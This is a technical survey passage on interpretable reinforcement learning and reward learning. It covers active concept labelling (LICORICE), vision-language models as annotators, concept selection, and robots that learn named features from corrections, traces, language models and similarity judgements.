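1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm keeps a random sample of the states, usually one in ten. Successive frames are almost identical, so labelling all of them would waste most of the effort.
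2. Five concept predictors train from scratch on the labels gathered so far.
3. The algorithm ranks the kept states by how much the five predictors disagree, and an annotator labels those at the top. Steps 2 and 3 repeat in batches until the round's share of the budget runs out.
4. The policy's own concept predictor trains on all the labels, and the action-choosing part then trains on its frozen output.

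DoorKey is a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The labeling budget was 300 states, split into two rounds of 150. In each round, the algorithm kept 1,500 candidates for labeling from the roughly 15,000 states the agent passed through.

For a concept with separate categories, the disagreement at state $s$ is

$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tilde g_i(s) = c\big]$$

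$N$ is the number of predictors and $\tilde g_i(s)$ is predictor $i$'s prediction. The bracket equals 1 if that prediction is $c$ and 0 otherwise, so $\alpha$ is the share of predictors that did not make the most common prediction. If three of five predictors predict "open" and two predict "closed", $\alpha = 1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. A unanimous vote gives 0, and a 2–2–1 split over three predictions gives 0.6. For a continuous quantity such as distance, the algorithm uses the variance of the five predictions instead. Neither score can detect an error that all five predictors share, because a state on which they all make the same wrong prediction goes to the bottom of the ranking.

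Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on five environments, all of which the agent saw as images. The table gives rewards as a percentage of what an agent earns when it trains on the true concept values. Three rival methods were allowed the same number of labels as LICORICE. One labelled the first states the agent met, another labelled random states throughout training, and the third labelled the states with the most disagreement, but did so all at the start. Joint training, the earlier method of Zabounidis and colleagues, had no limit on labels.

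| Environment | Concepts | States labelled | Concept error | Reward | Best rival's reward | States labelled in joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole (balance a pole) | 4 | 500 | 0.02 (squared error) | 100% | 36% | 4 million |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 5% | 99% | 89% | 4 million |
| DynamicObstacles (avoid moving balls) | 11 | 300 | 0% | 99% | 99% | 1 million |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 5% | 100% | 96% | 15 million |
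| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 24% | 100% | 98% | 10 million |

LICORICE matched the reward of joint training while using 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labelled states. Its lead over competing methods was large only in PixelCartPole.

When the researchers removed parts of the algorithm, the part that mattered most differed by environment. Using a single round cut the reward to 53% in PixelCartPole, and keeping consecutive frames cut it to 78% in DoorKey. Labelling without the disagreement ranking cut it to 58% in DynamicObstacles, but results there varied so much between runs that this figure is weak evidence. In Boxing the reward never fell below 98%, although using a single round raised the concept error from 5% to 14%.

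The saving in human effort is an estimate, because no person labelled anything. Ye and colleagues took the true values from the simulators' code or the games' memory and treated them as perfect human labels. The label budget also counts states, each of which needs a value for every concept, so 300 states in DoorKey means 3,600 values and 5,000 states in Pong means 35,000. At five seconds per value, the Pong labels would take one person about 49 hours, and joint training's 10 million states would take 11 years without a break. Some of the Pong concepts, such as the paddle's jerk (how fast its acceleration changes), would also be hard for a person to judge by eye.

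Reward is a poor guide to whether there are enough labels. In Pong, with only 1,000 labelled states, the agent earned 99% of the maximum reward while 65% of its concept predictions were wrong. A ball position that was off by one pixel counted as wrong, and such small errors may do little harm in play. But a designer who looked only at the reward would have stopped adding labels there, with concepts that a person could not rely on. The concepts need a separate check against held-out labels.

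Ye and colleagues also tested whether people could still correct a policy trained this way. In four environments they corrupted the concept values, for instance by changing each discrete value at random with a probability of 0.2. The reward dropped, then recovered as they restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most helpful. In DoorKey, correcting only the concept for whether the door was open changed the agent's action. As with the tag-playing robots, the corrections came from a perfect source.

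### Vision-language models as annotators

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text, so it can label concepts without a human annotator. In 2024, Ye and colleagues ran LICORICE with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents earned 88% of the maximum reward in DynamicObstacles and 83% in DoorKey, but only 22% in Boxing, 13% in Pong and 6% in PixelCartPole.

The labelling errors explain much of this pattern. On the three-by-three grid of DynamicObstacles, GPT-4o mislabelled each coordinate of the agent's position only 3–4% of the time. On DoorKey's slightly larger grid, it mislabelled the coordinates 36–41% of the time and whether the door was open 38% of the time, the latter not much better than chance. In Boxing, at least two-thirds of its position labels were more than five pixels off. In PixelCartPole, it labelled the cart's position and the pole's angle well,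 but did much worse on their velocities, which require comparing frames.

Buying more of these labels did not reliably help. In Boxing, the reward fell from 34% to 22% as the budget grew from 1,000 states to 3,000. In the three simpler environments, the trained concept predictor had almost exactly the same error as its annotator, GPT-4o, so it had learned GPT-4o's mistakes along with the concepts.

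No one seems to have repeated this test with newer models. *AtariBench* (2026) had models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 play Atari games, and agents trained for a single game still ranked first on 14 of the 16 games that allowed a comparison. This is only indirect evidence about labelling, because a model can read the screen correctly and still play badly.

For their household robot, Wen and colleagues used a newer annotator, GPT-5.1, and asked it easier questions. Each concept could be judged yes or no from a single image, and they instructed GPT-5.1 to answer "no" when in doubt. People had first removed any proposed concepts that were ambiguous, invisible to the camera, irrelevant or redundant. To save money, the researchers had one frame in every 50 labelled and copied its labels to the rest.

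They measured how far the robot got through a task before it first chose the wrong skill. On average, it completed 95% of the steps for storing food with the GPT-5.1 labels, compared with 43% when a vision-language model chose the skills directly. The figures were 85% and 68% for heating bread, 95% and 20% for serving cola, and 37% and 5% for brewing coffee. Performance dropped substantially on every task when the researchers replaced the GPT-5.1 labels with scores from CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. They report no accuracy figure for the labels themselves, so readers have to infer GPT-5.1's quality as an annotator from these results.

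The coffee task also shows how a designer can make up for weak labels by making the concepts less meaningful. Wen and colleagues add a second loss that favours concept values from which the correct skill is easy to predict. Raising its weight from 0 to 1 increased coffee completion from 44% to 80% (with the best tree depth for each weight), but lowered cola completion from 90% to 75%. Coffee completion rose because the task could reshape the concept values, which is also how leakage arises. Wen and colleagues warn that a heavy weight can distort the concepts.

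Machine labels can be unreliable even for simple concepts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) tested vision-language models by asking about the redness of each image in a pair. Their answers could contradict one another and the true order of redness. Giving the models example images in the right order could fix this without retraining.

A few expert labels can also recover much of the accuracy lost by using machine labels, at least in image classifiers. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) use the internal vectors of a pretrained vision model, in which similar images lie close together. An expert labels a small set of images, and a Gaussian process (a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty) spreads those labels to nearby images. On a data set of simple rendered objects, expert labels for 340 of the 48,000 training images gave a concept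 F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means no missed or false detections. Three methods that used only machine labels scored between 0.54 and 0.57, and full human labelling scored 0.99.

The advantage was smaller on bird photographs, where the scores were 0.82 or 0.89, depending on the vision model, against 0.79 for the best machine-only method. The machine-only methods relied on CLIP and another older model, so newer models might narrow the gap. One machine-only method scored 0.96 on its final classification task but only 0.57 on concepts, the same mismatch that Ye and colleagues found in Pong.

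### Machine labels as noisy hints

In a concept bottleneck, wrong labels in training can later give the policy wrong inputs. *CDE* (Concept-Driven Exploration; Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping the labels out of the policy's input. A language model takes the task description, such as "open the microwave door", and outputs the object to interact with, here the door handle. A vision model then marks the pixels that seem to belong to that object in the image from the robot's wrist camera. The marked area, or mask, serves as the concept.

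The encoder has to produce a vector from which a small network can redraw the mask. The error in the redrawn mask, $L_{\text{recons}}$, is an auxiliary loss, and it also gives the agent a bonus:

$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{env}} + \gamma\,\text{clip}(L_{\text{recons}}, 0, 1)$$

The first term is the ordinary reward, $\gamma$ is a weight, and the clip function keeps the error between 0 and 1. The error tends to be high when the camera sees the object from an unfamiliar position, so the bonus leads the arm to explore around the object. Because the wrist camera often misses the object, the encoder forms one vector for when the object is visible and another for when it is not. Once trained, the policy no longer needs the vision model.

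The policy succeeded in 88% of attempts on average over five simulated tasks, compared with 44% without the bonus and 77% without the second vector. On a real arm, with no further training, it lifted an object in 8 of 10 attempts.

These results did not depend on good masks. Mao and colleagues measured the overlap between the machine-drawn and true masks as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It ranged from 0.91 for the lifting task down to 0.17 for a cabinet and 0.007 for a knob. Even so, the policy succeeded on the knob task 77% of the time. In a separate test with artificial noise, success stayed at 70% or more on every task with masks that were only 25% accurate, whereas a policy that took the masks as input fell as low as 30%. (If accuracy here means the share of correct pixels, that test is easier than it sounds. A mask with three-quarters of its pixels flipped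 is mostly a negative of the true one, and contains as much information as a mask with one-quarter flipped.)

The overlap of 0.007 for the knob implies that the masks almost never covered it, so an encoder trained to redraw such masks could hardly have learned from them what a knob looks like. The masks used in training may have been somewhat better, because the system tracked them from frame to frame, while the overlap figures come from single images. But Mao and colleagues report only how often the robot succeeded, not how well its internal vectors identify the object. Their experiments are good evidence that rough labels can help an agent learn, but much weaker evidence that such labels make its features meaningful.

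### Deciding which concepts to label

A designer can avoid choosing concepts by letting them form without labels and naming them afterwards. *Escaping Local Views* did this by finding the input that each learned concept depended on most, such as a teammate or a particular enemy. However, the designer gives up control over which concepts form.

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* keeps that control. It starts from a list of candidate concepts that people understand, and picks the few that an agent most needs to tell apart situations with different consequences. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The distance between two states is the largest difference in $Q$ over all actions. The error of a set of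 concepts $\mathbf{c}$ is the largest distance between two states that the set cannot tell apart:

$$\epsilon(\mathbf{c}) = \max_{s,s':\ \mathbf{c}(s)=\mathbf{c}(s')}\ \max_a \left|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)\right|$$

The paper illustrates this with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in an odd-numbered state. If its only concept is "the number is even", it can stay in odd states and move on from even ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this earns 9.5 on average over the four starting states, which is the best possible. If its only concept is "the number is divisible by three", states 1, 2 and 4 look the same and must share one action. The best policy is then to keep moving until it reaches state 3, even though this means leaving state 1, and the average drops to 9.1.

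The guarantee is that, from any starting state, the best policy using the chosen concepts earns at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ less than the best policy overall. For "even" in the ring example, $\epsilon$ is 0, so the guarantee correctly implies that nothing is lost. For "divisible by three", $\epsilon$ is 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2. The bound is $2 \times 1.9 / 0.01 = 380$, although the true loss is never more than 0.9 and no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use unless $\epsilon$ is very close to zero.

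The selection algorithm searches for the set of $k$ concepts that minimizes the total distance between states the set fails to separate. The set must also separate at least 75% of the pairs of states that require different actions. The paper proves that a stricter version, which must separate the most distant pairs first and has no 75% rule, achieves the smallest possible $\epsilon$. The experiments did not use the strict ordering because it hurt performance, so the proof does not cover the version tested.

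When the concept values were perfect and the algorithm selected a quarter of the candidates, it earned more reward than the best of three simpler selection methods in four of five environments. The margin was 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. In the grid world, it consistently selected concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which two of the simpler methods left out.

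A labelling budget can be spent on adding concepts or on making them more accurate, but neither was enough alone. In CartPole, a policy with two concepts never scored more than 38 out of 100, however accurate they were. Policies whose concepts were 85% accurate scored at most 43, while a policy with three concepts at 95% accuracy reached 77.

A variant of the algorithm allows for such errors, assuming they are independent. If a concept's value is correct 90% of the time, two states that actually differ in it will look different with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. *ReCAP* (2026), which studies the related problem of which concept to consult next, drops the independence assumption.

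The paper also compared automatic with manual selection on a dataset of bird photographs. Earlier researchers had cut the dataset's 312 attributes to 112 by hand. The algorithm chose the same 112, but a simpler method that ranked attributes by how much they varied did too, so the test does not show that the more elaborate criterion is needed.

This method requires a policy already trained without a bottleneck and the value of every candidate concept in the sampled states. In the experiments, the simulators supplied those values. In a real kitchen, someone would have to label every candidate on a sample of images before learning which ones to drop, so the method would reduce labelling only in later training.

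The criterion also cannot detect a spurious correlation. For example, the candidate concepts for Pong include the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle, and both separate nearly the same states.

### Choosing single labels for a reward model

LICORICE collects labels for every concept in a chosen state, though the agent may be unsure about only one of them. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) choose one concept of one example to label at a time. Their paper, *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, studies the reward model used to train language models, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The model scores each answer on ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, and adds up the scores with weights that depend on the question. Each label records which of the two answers is better on one concept.

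Their best method asks for the label with the highest expected information gain. Suppose that many versions of the model are consistent with the labels so far, and that each gives a probability $p$ that the first answer is, say, more honest. Entropy, $\mathcal H$, measures the uncertainty in such a probability. It is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. The expected gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

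$$\text{gain} = \mathcal H\big(\mathbb E[p]\big) - \mathbb E\big[\mathcal H(p)\big]$$

If every version gives 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. A label would not help to choose between the versions, because they all make the same prediction. If half of the versions give 95% and the other half 5%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The gain is 0.71 bits, because the label would show which half is wrong. A method that used only the average prediction would rate the two comparisons equally.

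In tests on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with answers from 17 language models, this method improved concept accuracy fastest. A score that combined a concept's uncertainty with its influence on the reward came second. Choosing the concepts with the highest predicted variance was not clearly better or worse than choosing at random. All the methods predicted preferences about equally well, so here too performance on the main task did not reflect how accurate the concepts were.

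In the experiment, GPT-4o supplied the concept labels and the researchers computed the preferences as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts, without any human judgement. The concepts were therefore guaranteed to account for these preferences, but they may not fully account for those of real people.

The benefit also depended on the language model that turned the text into vectors. Choosing labels carefully helped with Llama 2, which came out before UltraFeedback, but extra concept labels brought little or no improvement with the later Llama 3, because its vectors already correlated strongly with the concepts. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had seen UltraFeedback in training, though a stronger model might also represent the concepts more clearly without having seen it.

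## Teaching and correcting named features

A concept bottleneck needs its list of concepts before training starts. The owner of a household robot may care about something missing from the list and notice this only when the robot carries coffee over a laptop. Several methods let a person then add or change a feature by moving the robot's arm or telling it what went wrong.

### How a robot misreads a correction

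These methods mostly use a linear reward, with a weight $\theta_i$ for each feature $\phi_i$. To learn the weights from a person's behaviour, the robot needs a model of how people choose. The usual choice is the Boltzmann, or noisily rational, model:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top \Phi(\tau)\big)$$

$\Phi(\tau)$ holds the feature totals along trajectory $\tau$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks high-reward trajectories. If there are only two trajectories and their rewards differ by 2, then with $\beta = 1$ the better one is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as the other, so the person picks it 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0$, the person chooses at random. Learning finds the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable.

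A correction works in a similar way. The person pushes the arm, and the robot works out how the push would change the rest of its planned path, from $\tau$ to $\tau_H$. It then moves its weights in the direction of the change in features:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\big(\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move. (The robotics papers discussed below print a minus sign here, which suits features treated as costs.)

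Now suppose the robot knows only two features, the mug's tilt and its height above the table. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, and happens to lift the mug by 5 centimetres at each of the ten remaining steps. The total height rises by 0.5 metres and the total tilt stays the same. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight on height rises by 0.5, and the robot has learned that this person likes mugs carried high. Next time it may carry the coffee higher but still over the laptop. If the push had been perfectly level, neither feature would have changed and the robot would have learned nothing. More corrections don't help, because the robot can explain them only by height or tilt.

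The robot can, however, notice that something is wrong. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, treat $\beta$ as a measure of confidence in the robot's features and estimate it afresh from each correction. For a push $a_H$, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\lVert a_H\rVert^2 - \lVert a_H^*\rVert^2}$$

where $a_H^*$ is the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A gentle upward nudge would have raised the mug by 5 centimetres, but the person pushed hard to the side. The large unexplained effort makes $\hat\beta$ small. When it falls below a threshold, the robot leaves its weights alone and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

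### Feature traces

The robot prompts a person for feature traces, which are guided movements that start where the feature's value is high and end where it is low, without the value rising in between. To teach "closeness to the laptop", the person holds a mug directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

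A small neural network $\phi$ learns the feature from the order of the states. It treats any two states as a contest that the state with the higher value should win:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

The training loss has two parts:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{equal}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

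The first sum covers every pair of states within a trace, where $s$ comes before $s'$ and should have the higher value. The second sum covers pairs of starting points, and pairs of end points, from different traces. The second sum is smallest when both states in a pair have the same value, so all traces end up with the same top and bottom values. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two sums. If a trace doesn't run the whole way from high to low, the person can say roughly where on the scale it starts and ends.

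This produces a lot of data with little effort. A trace of 31 states contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces supply 4,650, plus 90 pairs of matching ends. But the order of the states does not determine the spacing between their feature values. For example, the square of closeness falls along every trace just as closeness does, but a linear reward built on the square would penalise a moderate distance less.

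A longer study, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), taught six features to a real robot arm to test how closely the learned features matched the intended ones. Each intended feature had an exact formula, which the researchers compared with the network's output at 10,000 states spread over the arm's reach. Four traces were enough for height above the table and for closeness to the laptop. A more complicated feature, which penalised passing between two objects, needed more, and with ten traces the network learned only its general shape. The researchers also had to give the network either positions or orientations, because spurious correlations made it hard to train on both. This required further human input, since someone had to know which of the two mattered.

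The main comparison was with a baseline that learned the reward directly, by training a neural network on full demonstrations of the task. The network used the same known features plus the raw positions. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature that mattered. Feature teaching received up to ten traces, and the baseline received up to ten demonstrations, which were about twice as long. The reward built on the taught feature was closer to the true reward at every amount of data. It also improved steadily with more traces, while the baseline showed no such trend with more demonstrations.

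When the robot started with no features, the advantage of traces over direct learning depended on the task. Direct learning did as well in the end if the reward involved only height above the table, but traces led to better behaviour when the reward combined two or three features.

These results came from experts. In a separate test, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a mouse, giving ten traces for each feature. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to an untrained network's. Adding one of these features to a robot that already had the others still gave a better reward than learning directly from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But the advantage disappeared when the reward used only features taught by these novices. Using a mouse may have contributed, since several participants complained about it.

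The participants were also told which features to teach. Someone correcting a robot at home would have to work out what was missing, and Bobu and colleagues note that a person may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. (Similarity queries are one option for people who cannot name or show the feature they have in mind.)

Once the robot has the new feature, it returns to the push that prompted the lesson. Suppose the push lowered the total closeness to the laptop by 4. The researchers' implementation updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, so the weight on closeness goes from 0 to −4 and the weight on height stays the same.

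### Letting a language model supply the feature

People can often describe what matters in a task faster than they can demonstrate it, and in 2024 researchers began to use language models to turn these descriptions into features. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave GPT-4 a task description such as "bring me a fruit" and asked which types and colours of object were relevant. Their system then blanked out everything else in the image before the robot learned from demonstrations. Policies trained this way needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary imitation learning and worked better with new colours and distracting objects. In a study with 18 people, listing the relevant features by hand took significantly longer than using the language model and did not produce better policies.

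That method can only remove things from view, but later that year *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALGAE, which adds features. The robot starts with a single feature, the distance to its goal, fits that feature's weight and plans its best trajectory. GPT-4o receives this trajectory alongside a human demonstration, names a missing feature that would explain the difference, and writes the code to compute it. The cycle repeats until the two trajectories match.

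In simulation, ALGAE scored 0.90 on the laptop task after the goal had moved, where 0 is the worst possible trajectory and 1 the best. Learning from the raw state scored 0.40, and a language model that listed features without seeing the contrast scored 0.53. When the task was to keep away from a person, ALGAE did no better than another method that relied only on prompting (0.66 against 0.67). ALGAE also had help in deciding when to stop, because the experiments compared trajectories using the true features, which was intended to substitute for a person's verdict on the robot's behaviour.

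### Adding, generalising and removing features

A method that only adds features cannot undo a mistake or fix a feature that was too narrow, such as "laptop". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, which lets a single spoken or typed correction change the feature list in three ways. Language determines which features are on the list, and demonstrations then set their weights.

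Suppose the robot tracks the distance to its goal and the distance to a wooden bowl, and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX sends a series of questions to a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments:

1. ADD asks whether the current features already cover the correction. They do not, so the model proposes distance to the laptop and writes the code for it.
2. GENERALIZE asks for the intention behind the correction, which here is to protect electronic devices from liquid. It then checks whether each feature should be broader. The scene description lists the laptop as "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". Only the last of these fits the intention, so "distance to the laptop" becomes "distance to electronic objects".
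3. MASK asks, one feature at a time, whether the robot still needs it. The bowl goes.

The order matters, because a newly added feature may itself need broadening, and MASK should judge features in their final form.

The first experiment used a small grid in which a robot had to reach a goal. In the kitchen version, the robot had to avoid hot appliances, and a fridge was included as a distraction. The correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove". Seven scenarios covered every combination of the three edits. The comparison methods were ALGAE, which only adds features; a method that lists every feature it can generate and then only removes features; and a single request to GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

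| Edits needed | ALGAE (adds only) | Removes only | Single request | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Remove | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and remove | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Remove and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

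Methods that can make only one kind of edit predictably fail in scenarios designed to need others. Comparison with the single request is more informative, because that method could in principle make any edit. Its results were erratic, with a score of 0.99 in one of the harder scenarios and 0.64 in the simplest. Breaking the job into narrow questions evidently made the same language model more dependable.

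In 105 separate trials of each operation, it still made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time for ADD, 5.7% for GENERALIZE and 3.8% for MASK. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one.

A second experiment followed a simulated arm through five corrections in a row, with the objects changing in between. In the coffee version, the user first wrongly asks the robot to go near the bowl, then asks it to protect the laptop, and later tells it to ignore the bowl. In the fourth stage, a phone lies beside the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the user is satisfied. But the robot's list contains only the laptop, and it avoids the phone only because the two are close together. The error becomes visible in the fifth stage, when the laptop is gone and the robot no longer avoids the phone. A person who judges by behaviour alone has no reason to correct the robot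 in stage four, although its features are already wrong.

Over this sequence and two similar ones (a candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones), FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, for understanding what they wanted and for leaving other behaviour intact. Compared with the method that only removes features, the difference was significant only for understanding. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. The researchers later combined the participants' sentences with expert demonstrations on a real arm, without anyone correcting the arm while it was running. FLEX again reached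 the intended reward by the end of each sequence.

FLEX uses the words only to choose features. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" is also about a weight, but FLEX doesn't use that information.

### Asking about features the person neglected

FLEX relies on the user to notice a problem, whereas Merker and colleagues' Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) looks for one in the demonstrations. A feature that someone controls varies little from one demonstration to the next, while a neglected one varies a lot. This variation can reveal that a feature was neglected, but not whether the person was indifferent or inattentive to it, because both produce the same demonstrations.

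What counts as "a lot" differs between tilt and distance. The researchers therefore simulate many demonstrators, some of whom optimise a given feature while others ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. For any set $U$ of possibly neglected features, the method then computes

$$P(U \mid \sigma_1^2,\dots,\sigma_k^2) \propto P(U)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid o_i)$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$ across the real demonstrations, and $o_i$ is 0 if the feature belongs to $U$ and 1 otherwise. The robot picks the most probable set and tells the person, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The person then gives further demonstrations with that feature in mind.

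The robot also assumes a low $\beta$ for the laptop in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new demonstrations, and the reverse for the features that the person had controlled all along. It therefore no longer treats the erratic distances from the laptop in the original demonstrations as evidence that the laptop is unimportant.

In simulation, the robot received ten initial demonstrations that ignored one or two of four relevant features, followed by up to five targeted ones. It recovered the reward better when it asked about features that ASQ picked than when it asked about random ones, although the gain depended on which features the demonstrator had ignored. Ignoring the height above the table did little harm because trajectories that did well on the other three features tended to stay low anyway.

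The test with people is harder to interpret. Twelve participants guided a real arm by hand under three conditions, in which the robot only asked for demonstrations, first showed what it would do, or named the neglected feature. Naming the feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. The difference was statistically significant but small, and most of it seems to come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. Without the adjusted values of $\beta$, the demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others. When the adjustment was applied in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation may help mainly by letting the robot take into account what the person was attending to.

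People who had only watched the robot often misidentified the neglected feature, while those given an explanation that named it mostly concentrated on it and paid less attention to the other features. But they could not tell from the name alone what to do about the feature. Some took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. Explanations did not reduce the effort participants reported, and only five of the twelve preferred them, while another five preferred to watch the robot first.

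The study did not evaluate the variance test with real people, because the researchers chose the neglected feature in advance and the explanation was always correct.

### Whose priorities the language model supplies

All the methods that use language models depend on what the models have learned about people's usual preferences. This is often a good guide. Most people, for example, don't want coffee spilled on a laptop. But these usual preferences can also replace those of the person the robot is working for without anyone noticing.

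In ASQ, when the scene contains irrelevant objects, GPT-5.2 first selects the features the robot may ask about. It is prompted to choose those "a typical human" would consider necessary and to exclude any whose importance is unclear. Distance to a bowl would probably be excluded. If the bowl is a family heirloom, its owner might demonstrate the task without attending to it, and the robot would never ask about it. The simulations could not reveal this failure because the simulated users gave no weight to the extra objects. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask users whether an uncertain feature matters to them.

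FLEX has a related difficulty in deciding how far to generalise. The same sentence, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", could come from someone who wants to protect all electronics or only the laptop that holds their unfinished thesis. Three of the kitchen scenarios start from the same two features and the same correction about the stove, but their expected edits differ. FLEX scored at least 0.99 on all three, so either other details of the scenes indicated the right edit or the score did not penalise the wrong one. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense handles widely shared preferences easily but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

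One remedy is to have the robot ask when the language model is unsure. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in a way the instruction does not explain. For example, a user might take a direct route to throw away a can in one scene but a detour in another, where there is a laptop. The language model then lists possible hidden preferences, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability. The robot adopts a preference if it stands out as the most likely, and asks the user if the probabilities are spread out (high entropy). This should work for "my favourite object", which a language model has no basis for guessing. It does not help when the model is confident but wrong, because the robot will not ask.

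Showing people the proposed features avoids that problem. In their 18-person study, Peng and colleagues also let participants edit the language model's list, which took significantly less time than writing one from scratch. But the researchers set the objectives, as they did in the user studies of FLEX and ASQ. None of the three studies measured how often people would notice a missing feature that mattered only to them.

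## Learning from people's judgements of similarity

To teach a feature with traces or sentences, a person has to know which feature is missing. Many people cannot say what they look for in a robot's movements, but they can answer a similarity query, which means watching three movements and saying which two are most alike. Suppose a person picks one movement that swings left around the laptop and one that swings right. This choice suggests that the person cares about the distance from the laptop rather than the direction.

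Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced similarity queries for robot trajectories in *SIRL*. They argue that people's preferences change more often than the features behind them. Someone may want a favourite mug carried low over the table in case it slips, but want more clearance when steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's camera. The same person may want a full mug kept away from the laptop, but an espresso placed near it to leave the rest of the table free. Height and distance to the laptop matter every time, but with different weights. A robot that has learned both features can use them to learn each new preference. In each query, people compare three trajectories because they are better at relative judgements than at deciding whether two things count as similar.

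### From answers to distances

The dissimilarity of two trajectories is the squared distance between the vectors that the encoder $\phi$ computes for them, $d(A,B) = \lVert\phi(A)-\phi(B)\rVert^2$. When a person answers that $A$ and $B$ are alike and $C$ is the odd one out, training reduces the triplet loss:

$$L = \max\big(d(A,B)-d(A,C)+\alpha,\,0\big) + \max\big(d(A,B)-d(B,C)+\alpha,\,0\big)$$

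The loss is zero once $A$ and $B$ are closer to each other than either is to $C$, by at least the margin $\alpha$. Let $A$ pass to the left of the laptop, $B$ to the right and $C$ straight over it. An encoder that tracks only the position of the arm puts $C$ in the middle. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss before and after training might be:

| | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $d(A,B)$ | $d(A,C)$ and $d(B,C)$ | Loss |
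|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| After | (−0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | 4.25 | 0 |

Before training, each term is $4 - 1 + 1 = 4$. After training, each would be $1 - 4.25 + 1 = -2.25$, but the formula sets negative values to 0. The second coordinate now separates the trajectory that endangers the laptop from the two that don't.

However, nothing in the training attached a name to that coordinate. Rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees changes neither the distances between them nor the loss, so similarity answers leave the choice of axes as open as unlabelled images do. They do determine which trajectories lie close together, so the resulting space arranges trajectories roughly as people would.

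### What a preference teaches instead

The more common question shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. Researchers usually interpret the answer with the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(\phi(A))}}{e^{R(\phi(A))} + e^{R(\phi(B))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model from the previous section with two options and $\beta = 1$. Training fits the reward $R$, and often the encoder, to the person's choices.

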